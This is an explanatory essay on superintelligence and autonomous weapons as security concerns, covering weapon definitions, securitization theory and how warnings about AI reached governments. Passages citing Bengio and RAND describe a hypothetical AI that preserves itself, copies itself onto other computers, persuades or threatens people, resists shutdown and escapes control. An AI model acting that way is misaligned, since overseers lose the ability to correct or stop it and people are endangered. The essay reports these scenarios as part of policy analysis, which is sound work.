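# Superintelligence and autonomous weapons as security concerns, and how security institutions have responded

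## What the two concerns are and who the security institutions are

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Researchers and campaigners warned about both, and their warnings have since reached security institutions, the bodies responsible for identifying and countering threats to states or to international peace, such as defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the UN Security Council.

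### Superintelligence

The classic statement of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument does not establish how fast the improvements would come, since each design may be harder to improve on than the last. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (passage reproduced on Bookmate).

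A security version of the worry is older still. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, Good supposed the machines would meet at a summit and decide to join into one. The tone is half joking, and the guessed date was 1978, but the paper already raises the questions of who owns the machine and what happens if rivals each have one.

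The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Wikipedia, he defines a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. The chess program Fritz plays far better than people do but is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term does not refer to a fixed level of ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that "Super Intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" as the official US term. The new term also covers ordinary AI, so it does not mean the same thing as superintelligence.

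AGI matters to the argument mainly because superintelligence might soon follow it. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reasoned that once developers had trained a model as good at AI research as the best few people in a laboratory, they could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. He reported that some experts estimate it would take between a few months and a few years to get from AGI to superintelligence. He also acknowledged that research obstacles could delay the whole process by decades.

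The concern about superintelligence comes in two forms. In the first, the system does exactly what its owners want. Whoever sets its goals has scientific, planning and persuasive ability that no rival can match, and can use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building an equally capable system. A state in that position could dominate all the others.

The other form is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Bengio describes how this could start from an ordinary instruction. A system that pursues almost any long-term goal will do better if it keeps running, so it may try to preserve itself as a means to that goal, even if no one asked it to. If people saw the system doing harm, they would want to switch it off. It would then have reason to copy itself onto other computers, to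 persuade or threaten people, and, once it no longer depended on them, to get rid of them.

That argument depends on a system having long-term goals and some freedom to act, so it applies much less to a program that only answers questions. Bengio replies that developers will build agents because they are worth a great deal of money and military advantage. As evidence, Bengio cited a survey of nearly 3,000 machine learning authors in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but not that their probabilities are reliable, since nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind.

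For a state that fears domination by a rival with superintelligence, the obvious remedy is to build it first. But rushing to do so is one of the more likely ways to lose control of it.

### Autonomous weapon systems

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies the term to any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after somebody has switched it on. The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the missing word, but the change makes little difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

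The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these weapons as ones that can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". According to the ICRC, sensors pick up heat, shape, weight, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the reading matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

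Neither definition mentions AI. What counts is the part a person plays in choosing the target, and the usual shorthand for that part is a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the shorthand to the Pentagon's categories:

- In the loop: a person selects the individual target or the specific group of targets, and the weapon does the rest. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous.
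- On the loop: the weapon selects and engages, while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this operator-supervised, and its directive still counts the weapon as autonomous.
- Out of the loop: after activation, nobody needs to do anything more.

Officials use these terms loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text does not support this. It has a category for weapons that need no further operator input, and it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Perhaps the official meant only that a person always decides to launch, which is true but resolves very little. Many states and campaigners want a standard of "meaningful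 human control" instead, but they have not agreed on what it means.

### Four weapons

A landmine explodes when enough pressure or movement triggers its fuse. It may contain no computer, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will set it off or when. The ICRC therefore counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. The Pentagon's definition also seems to cover mines, but Directive 3000.09 excludes them as a policy choice.

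A ship's missile defence gun is an easier case. Once the crew switches on automatic mode, radar detects an incoming missile and the gun fires without waiting for approval, though an operator can stop it. The gun is autonomous under both definitions, with a human on the loop. It is also among the least controversial of these weapons because it targets missiles and the crew monitors it.

Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, can be autonomous or semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, compares several. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 up to the final dive. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can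 reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator still decides whether to engage or abort. So the same machine could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on the orders of the unit that flies it, and an inspector who can examine only the airframe might be unable to tell which.

Suppose an operator marks a particular truck as a drone's target, jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone flies on and hits the truck. Under both definitions, the drone is not an autonomous weapon because a person selected the target, though this looks like the most alarming of the four cases. The Pentagon classes weapons that home in on a selected target as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC's definition excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target. If the drone loses the truck and searches for another, it becomes an autonomous weapon under both definitions.

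The distinction is harder to apply to groups of targets. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

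Some analysts think the definition focuses on the wrong thing. *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns drones to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator. The ICRC paper, by contrast, leaves out computer tools that help people decide. The CSIS position follows the logic of the US definition, which has always been based on who selects the target. Its drawback is that the category would become much wider and include a good deal of command software.

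### Where the concerns separate and where they meet

A weapon can be autonomous without any intelligence, as a landmine is. A superintelligent system, meanwhile, need not have weapons. Good's oracle answered questions, and the system in Bengio's scenario acts largely through copying, hacking and persuasion. A treaty banning every autonomous weapon would therefore not affect such a system, nor would a halt to superintelligence research remove any landmines.

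The evidence for the two concerns also differs. Militaries and lawyers can examine autonomous weapons in use and argue over particular strikes, but for superintelligence they have only arguments, forecasts and the behaviour of weaker systems. However, a faulty weapon's range and ammunition limit the damage it can do, unless a strike sets off a wider war, whereas loss of control over a superintelligence has no comparable limit.

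Even so, the two concerns share some difficulties, most plainly speed. Navies let guns fire automatically because an incoming missile leaves the crew so little time, and CSIS expects data and decisions across the whole battlefield to come faster than human operators can handle. Bengio argues that governments may take longer to put rules and international agreements in place than companies take to release the next frontier system.

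Speed encourages people to give general instructions and let machines fill in the particulars. For weapons, the ICRC proposes limiting the types of target, the area and the duration so tightly that a commander can judge every possible strike beforehand. It is hard to see how such limits would work for a very capable general system, which is valuable because it finds courses of action that its user had not thought of.

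This complicates accountability. The ICRC insists that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and must answer for that judgment. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike. After a loss of control, it might be easy to name the company or ministry at fault, but blame would do little good if nobody could stop the system.

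Competition accelerates the other three. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. CSIS warns that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and wants experiments now. Bengio also takes rivalry as given, but concludes that states need verifiable treaties. He conceded in 2024 that no reliable means of verification existed. The disagreement is largely about whether states can ever verify a rival's restraint.

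As of late 2026, neither technology has reached its most advanced form. Frontier models outperform specialists at some tasks but are weaker at others, so they fall short of superintelligence, though their measured abilities are growing fast. On weapons, CSIS wrote in mid-2026 that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can take a goal and carry out the whole mission itself, and that Russia's V2U had come closest. The same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which shows that the terms are not yet settled. The paper is more definite about Ukraine, where it reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, automatic target recognition is routine, and a single attack drone still typically takes three to six people.

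### The institutions

The bodies that have taken up these concerns have very different powers.

| Institution | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Defence ministries and armed forces | Buy and use AI and weapons, write their own rules for them, deter rivals |
| Intelligence agencies | Assess what other states are building and what it could do |
| Presidents, prime ministers and their security staffs | Give orders to ministries and agencies |
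| Legislatures | Regulate, grant or refuse money, demand reports |
| Government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Test frontier models for dangerous abilities |
| UN Security Council | Debate threats to peace and bind states, unless a permanent member vetoes |
| UN General Assembly | Adopt non-binding resolutions by vote |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Negotiate binding rules on particular weapons, by consensus of its 128 parties |
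| ICRC | Interpret the law of war and propose new rules, with no vote on them |

The ICRC is a humanitarian body and not a security institution, but the weapons talks lean heavily on its definitions.

Several of the American entries are changing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, described as the military's 12th combatant command. The command was still being set up two months later, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the guidance meant to get it started.

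## How a technical risk becomes a security matter

Climate change is clearly a more fundamental threat to life than terrorism, as McDonald points out in *Emergency measures?* (2024). Both dangers are uncertain, and governments deal with both mainly by managing risk. Yet terrorism was prominent on Western security agendas in the early 2000s, while climate change was treated very differently. The size of a danger therefore does not determine whether security institutions take it up, and securitization theory is an attempt to explain what does.

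### From a claim to exceptional powers

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security* (1998). They wanted security studies to cover economic, social and environmental dangers as well as military ones. Critics objected that almost any serious problem would then count as a security problem. The three replied that security is a particular kind of politics that people can apply to almost any subject but usually don't.

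The process starts when someone with authority says that a threat endangers the survival of something people value. Suppose an interior minister announces that terrorists will soon use AI to design a pathogen and that the nation may not survive it. In securitization theory, the minister is the securitizing actor, the nation is the referent object, and the announcement is a securitizing move.

The claim changes nothing until an audience accepts it, or at least does not oppose it. Which audience matters depends on what the speaker wants. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), notes that a speaker can convince thousands of people and still gain no new powers, because the people who give moral support may not be able to grant authority. A minister who wants new powers needs the agreement of the cabinet or parliament. A scientist who makes the same claim in a newspaper might convince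 most of its readers without changing what any official is allowed to do.

If the right audience agrees, the speaker can take exceptional measures and, as Vuori puts it, "break the rules" that normally constrain policy. The minister might secretly order companies to hand over their models, or close a data centre without going to court.

The theory relies on the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action rather than just describing it, such as a promise or a bet. Wæver compares securitization to raising a bet, since a politician who calls an issue a matter of survival raises the political stakes. Vuori points out that the comparison fails in one respect, because a state can take security measures without ever declaring a threat, whereas nobody can bet without performing the speech act.

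The theory can explain how a warning about superintelligence gains acceptance, but judging whether the warning is correct requires examining the AI research itself.

The last step is also disputed. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, observes that the original theory counts securitization as successful only when extraordinary measures follow, although many security policies are not exceptional. Floyd also asks why scholars rather than practitioners should set the test for success. Both objections matter for AI because much of what governments do about it, such as testing models or publishing reports, breaks no rules.

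Autonomous weapons fit the theory less well. They are military technology from the start, so nobody has to argue that they are a security matter. Campaigners mostly ask governments to treat them instead as a question of law and humanitarian protection. Vuori's account of nuclear weapons suggests that humanitarian arguments can achieve more than apocalyptic ones, because the humanitarian arguments led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

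### Threats to all of humanity

In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to larger claims. The Copenhagen School had mostly studied states and similar groups, which easily see each other as threats. It is hard to find an audience for security claims on behalf of the whole world. Macrosecuritisation means presenting a threat to something larger than a state, such as a civilisation, humanity or the planet, in a way that can bring many smaller security claims under it. In Indonesia during the Cold War, for example, the global fight against communism merged easily with an older local fear of "bad elements". The War on Terror did not catch on there in the same way.

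Security claims at the international level have a practical weakness. Most states have laws that give officials extra powers in a national emergency, whereas an international declaration of a climate emergency, Vuori notes, mainly records that the threat exists and is serious.

Losing control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, so people who fear it have reason to speak about humanity. People who fear that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate others will tend to speak about the nation, because the danger is to particular states.

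Nathan Sears, a political scientist, wrote a dissertation on what happens when these two ways of speaking compete. Its abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sears argues that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can act for humanity's security. They may agree while their leaders think mainly about a danger to humanity, but once leaders think mainly about a danger to the nation, they put national power first and fear their rival more than the shared threat.

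According to Sears, three things influence which view wins: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much power the domestic groups promoting each view have over officials, and what political leaders believe about the threat. The dissertation applies these to the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

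The atomic bomb is a good example. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work, and its author summarises the history in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had organised their defence around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. Deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer but the eventual war much worse, so each generation has a reason to leave the problem to the next. The author thinks AI could go the same way if the risk in any one period looks small enough to accept.

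It is less clear that talk of national security causes the failure. Leaders who already fear a rival will speak of national survival, so the language may be a symptom of the rivalry. Cold War enemies could also sometimes agree on a common danger, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations unconvincing and look instead at how people think about time, since a warning about a global threat implies that humanity's time may run out.

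Success would not necessarily be welcome either. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security*, a reply to Sears's earlier work, whether a policy of protecting humanity would end up globalising power. People who saw every dangerous technology as a threat to humanity might accept a great deal of surveillance to detect it.

### Two ways of speaking about AI

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied the theory to 25 American statements and documents about AI. It appeared in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the research and has a stake in the subject.

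The texts came from government bodies, from technical and scientific organisations and experts, and from two press outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. The authors labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared, noted which codes appeared together, and reread the passages with the most significant combinations.

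They found two ways of speaking in the government texts. Officials who speak of a threat point to an enemy and call for urgent, exceptional action, while those who speak of risk describe conditions that could lead to harm, often with no enemy in view, and ask for precautions and safety margins. The minister in the pathogen example was speaking of a threat, but could have spoken of risk by saying that AI is making biology easier to misuse and that developers should test for this before they release a model.

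Two official texts show the contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for 20.3 percent of all codings and "militarization" for 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" accounted for 3.3 percent and "militarization" for 10.7 percent. That report referred to China 696 times. Across all 25 texts, "regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once.

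The authors think an institution's mandate explains much of the difference, because defence and security bodies exist to deal with adversaries. They also considered whether the president's party mattered. Texts from the first Trump administration mentioned threats more often, but the sample was too small to tell, and a 2020 Trump order was framed more in terms of risk.

Most of the technical and scientific texts presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. The main exception was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, which presented China as a threat to the United States and the "free world". Two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security matter.

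The study has serious limits. The sample consists of government documents chosen because they explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so it cannot show how much official talk about AI takes this form. A code's share also depends on the document's subject. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codings in a Congressional Research Service report, but that report was titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. More fundamentally, word counts can show attempts at securitization but not whether any audience accepted them. The texts also stop in 2024, before the second Trump administration.

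They are also all American, and the same words can mean different things elsewhere. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China and finds that all three talk about safety, risk and accountability, but their rules differ widely. In China, AI security is tied to social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance. Two governments that both call AI a security risk may therefore have little to negotiate about.

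### The case against a security framing

The most immediate drawback of treating AI as a security matter is secrecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argues that officials could dismiss outside experts because they have not seen the classified systems, and could keep decisions about risks and benefits from public scrutiny. Leicht also thinks the change would be irreversible, because some companies would have built their position on defence contracts and the Pentagon would have another budget to protect.

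Civilian harms may get less attention when AI is treated as a security matter. A ministry focused on adversaries has no particular reason to ask whether a benefits office's software treats claimants fairly. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, a 2025 comment on British policy from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, warns that relying on technical experts and industry partners can narrow the debate about AI's broader implications.

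Racing for AI leadership can also create security risks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies have adopted this argument. Amazon told the US government in 2025 that the country's economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a similar effect inside the military, where arms-race thinking weakens established safety engineering and endangers soldiers and civilians. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that, at the extreme, a state might attack a rival's data centres before the rival could finish a transformative system.

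In March 2025, Leicht responded to a proposal that states deter one another by threatening sabotage, objecting to its assumption that security agencies are bound to take over advanced AI. Several groups gain if people believe this. Leading developers could use government ties to keep out newcomers, and defence contractors could win business. Safety advocates might expect Republicans to accept rules for a strategic technology more readily than for a commercial one. Other people then adapt their proposals to the trend they expect. Leicht jokingly gives the example of renaming a safety institute, and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few weeks before. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) had already made much the same complaint about *Situational Awareness*.

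The charge is hard to prove. People can profit from a correct forecast, and Leicht accepts that an external shock could bring the security agencies in anyway. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. In early 2025 Leicht cited the Pentagon's small spending on advanced AI and the lack of any strong push to adapt its command structure. By September 2026 the Pentagon was planning an entire command for autonomous warfare. This is consistent with the forecast having been right, but also with its repetition having persuaded the Pentagon to act.

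### The case for it

The main argument for treating a technical risk as a security matter is that security institutions have means that others lack. One is money, since invoking national security tends to bring a state additional resources and legitimacy. Leicht replies that private investors already pay for AI development. They do pay to build models, but they have much less reason to pay for defences that earn no profit.

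A technical risk can also become a security matter because security agencies have the expertise to assess it. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, a government needs people who know how such weapons work, many of whom are in its security agencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that concern about AI has drawn in the parts of the US Department of Homeland Security that deal with weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity.

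Some tasks also require a state's authority. A company cannot deter a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models, which is presumably why *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists national deterrence strategies alongside technical standards that auditors can check. Governments can also compel companies to act, though they often need no security argument for this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a duty to report training runs and test results is ordinary regulation, like the rules drug makers and airlines already face. They think AI would probably have to be securitized before a state could register, monitor and control every model above a certain ability.

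Verification may be the strongest argument for treating advanced AI as a security matter. If states agreed to restrict it, each would want to know whether the others were cheating, and intelligence agencies already try to find out what rivals are hiding. Several proposals in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) focus on things a state might be able to track, such as computing hardware and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bengio conceded in 2024 that no reliable verification method yet existed, which still counts against relying on verification but is also a reason to give the problem to people with experience of it.

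National measures sometimes help everybody. If the United States forced its companies to protect their model weights from China, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. However, the convention had no verification system and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret programme, which weakens the precedent.

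The security framing therefore seems easiest to defend when rivals fear the same thing, such as a terrorist with a pathogen or a system that nobody controls, and much harder when the aim is to reach superintelligence first. Unfortunately, the same ministries handle both cases, and the objection about secrecy applies to both. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk and would eventually return AI to ordinary politics, though they admit that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent.

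### Five responses

It is difficult to observe whether an audience has accepted a threat. What institutions do is easier to check, and five kinds of response are worth keeping apart:

- **Naming a threat.** An official or institution says publicly that AI endangers a state, international peace or humanity.
- **Assessing it.** People with access to evidence, such as intelligence analysts or model testers, examine how likely and how serious the danger is.
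- **Creating an office.** A body with its own staff and mandate has the continuing job of dealing with the danger.
- **Spending money.** A legislature or ministry pays for work on it, in sums that one can compare with other programmes.
- **Accepting a limit.** An institution gives up something it could do and might want to do, such as using a certain weapon or training a certain model.

An institution can name a threat without taking any other step to address it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AGI development. The commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation created no office and provided no funding.

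The responses need not come in this order either. Armed forces can buy autonomous weapons for years before any minister calls them a danger. Spending is especially easy to misread, since a government that fears a rival's AI may spend the money on building its own. Limits are also easy to misread. A state that stops selling chips to a competitor restricts its own companies' trade, but not what its own armed forces or laboratories may build.

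## How warnings about superintelligence reached governments

For half a century after Good's papers, the argument about superintelligence circulated mainly among philosophers and computer scientists. Open letters, company executives, government contractors and think tanks then brought it into official meetings within about three years. The early warnings were about a machine that nobody could control, but by late 2024 many warnings addressed to Washington were that a rival might get superintelligence first.

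### Letters and executives in 2023

Bostrom's 2014 book helped start a series of open letters and declarations, most of which asked researchers to be careful and asked governments for very little. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, went further and called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers did not pause, and current systems are far more powerful than GPT-4, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* observes.

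In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence declaring that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about remedies could sign it. Signatories included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers.

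The executives' signatures made the warning much harder for governments to ignore, because a minister can dismiss a philosopher's thought experiment more easily than a company's statement that its own product might kill everyone. The signatures also exposed the executives to accusations of self-interest, since companies gain when people believe their products are immensely powerful.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety about a week later. He had met the three executives shortly before the statement appeared, so the statement probably wasn't the only reason for his decision.

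Britain also chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, the Chinese delegation raised the issue of control, saying AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the American delegation spoke mainly against certain governments using it for censorship and repression. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that states could not leave AI development to companies alone. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke of human extinction and suggested a Council working group on AI. The meeting produced no resolution or working group.

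The summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked with Turing during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly because of problems of control. The meeting led to two lasting results, a British institute to test models and an international scientific report chaired by Bengio. In terms of the five responses set out earlier, governments had named the danger, begun to assess it and created an office, but had not accepted any limit on what they could build.

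### The rival enters the argument

In late 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, the US State Department's nonproliferation bureau gave Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, a contract worth about $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. The consultants spoke to more than 200 people in government, industry and research, and published their action plan in March 2024. They described two dangers, weaponization and loss of control, and compared the possible effect on global security to that of the introduction of nuclear weapons.

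The report recommended that Congress create an agency to license any training run above a set amount of computing power, that the government tighten export controls, and that it consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. These measures resemble the ones a nonproliferation office already uses. The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views, and Congress did not create the agency. The report matters mainly because a security bureau had paid for a document that discussed loss of control.

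Mark Beall, one of its three authors, had earlier worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. In a later talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall calls AGI a greater challenge than nuclear threats or great-power competition, and says that legislators' lack of preparation is more dangerous than any foreign adversary. Beall also warns that America could lose AGI leadership to authoritarian control, although this concern calls for different policies from the first. The talk proposes export controls, deterrence and faster military adoption, together with diplomacy with China.

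Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, combined them and gave priority to rivalry. The essay extrapolated from the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4, about four years apart, when more computing power and better algorithms took models from roughly a preschooler's ability to that of a bright secondary school pupil. Another jump of the same size would produce, by around 2027, a system able to do the work of an AI researcher. Like Bengio, Aschenbrenner expected many copies of such a system to bring superintelligence soon afterwards, by doing a decade of research in a year or less.

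The essay then turns to war. *AGI as National Security*, a set of anonymous notes on the essay, records its main comparison: a technological lead of 20 to 30 years gave one side total dominance in the 1991 Gulf War, and superintelligence could compress a century of military research into a few years. Such a lead might even neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the laboratories to secure their secrets against China, and expected the US government to take over the work eventually.

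The essay addressed loss of control by arguing that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to slow down and make the system safe, whereas a race decided by a few months would leave no time for this. This argument turns fear of the system into a reason to build it quickly. It holds only if the leader uses its lead to slow down and the rival doesn't speed up in response, and there is little reason to count on either.

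In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating in defence procurement.

The one-sentence statement of 2023 described AI as an extinction risk to the whole world and called for mitigating it. The commission's recommendation a year later treated AGI as a capability that the United States should race to acquire. The commission defined AGI as something that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others mean by superintelligence, but its recommendation did not address how to control such a system. The Gladstone report falls between the two, since it kept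 the concern about loss of control but placed it next to weaponization and was written for an American reader.

Nobody had refuted the older worry, but the speakers and the audience had changed, and a commission set up to study competition with China naturally focuses on that competition. Some individuals also changed their emphasis. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 sentence, had by March 2025 co-written MAIM, a proposal that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

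The commission's phrase invokes the precedent of the Manhattan Project. Fear of a German bomb drove the project's scientists until the day Germany surrendered, but *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Germany had no serious nuclear programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists had judged that a bomb would take three or four years and arrive too late to matter, and they were short of materials and workers. The parallel with China is only partial, because Chinese companies plainly are building advanced AI. But a company that wants a better model is not the same as a state with a crash programme for superintelligence, and the commission's recommendation made sense mainly as an answer to such a programme.

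Congress did not fund the project. The Trump administration nevertheless adopted the commission's tone. On its first day in office, in January 2025, it revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In February, at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In a November 2025 order, President Trump compared the urgency of a new Energy Department programme, the Genesis Mission, to that of the Manhattan Project, but the programme's purpose is to apply AI to science, not to acquire AGI.

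### RAND's five problems

The clearest restatement of the whole concern for defence planners came from RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published it in February 2025 as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, and Mitre presented it to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee a month later. The paper opens with the question of what the US government would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of human ones. It sorts the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into five problems.

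- **Wonder weapons.** The million programmers might find so many flaws in an enemy's networks that one cyberattack would disable its means of cyber retaliation. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", after a phrase from nuclear strategy. A state that expects such a strike has reason to act before it comes.
- **Systemic shifts.** No single weapon decides anything, but AGI changes what armies are good at as they adopt it. It might favour forces that find targets over forces that hide, large numbers over precision, or central command over local initiative. A navy that relies on hidden submarines, for example, would lose a great deal if AI made the sea easier to search.
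- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step in making a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but adds that AI agents may also help with some of the practical work.
- **Artificial entities.** A system with advanced programming skills might "break out of the box", operate across the internet and pursue goals its designers never intended. In the extreme case it resists being turned off.
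- **Instability.** Countries and companies race, misread each other's progress, and start a conflict that nobody wanted. What a government believes about a rival's AGI could matter as much as what the rival actually has, so this problem can arise even if AGI never does.

The list is useful because it separates claims that the essays and recommendations of 2024 had combined. Loss of control, which the list calls artificial entities, is now one item of five. Three others (wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability) concern relations between states, and the item on nonexperts concerns terrorism and crime. A defence ministry has departments for nearly all of these problems, but none for artificial entities.

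Mitre's analysis weakens the case for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Being first matters most if AGI yields a wonder weapon. On systemic shifts in power, Mitre cites research on military innovation suggesting that adopting a technology well matters more than making the breakthrough. If that is right, a country could reach AGI second and still come out ahead. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk Mitre gave in June 2025 to a Pentagon programme that brings in outside experts. In the talk, Mitre warned that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. A crash programme to get a wonder weapon, for instance, would worsen instability and leave less time to make sure the system has the right goals.

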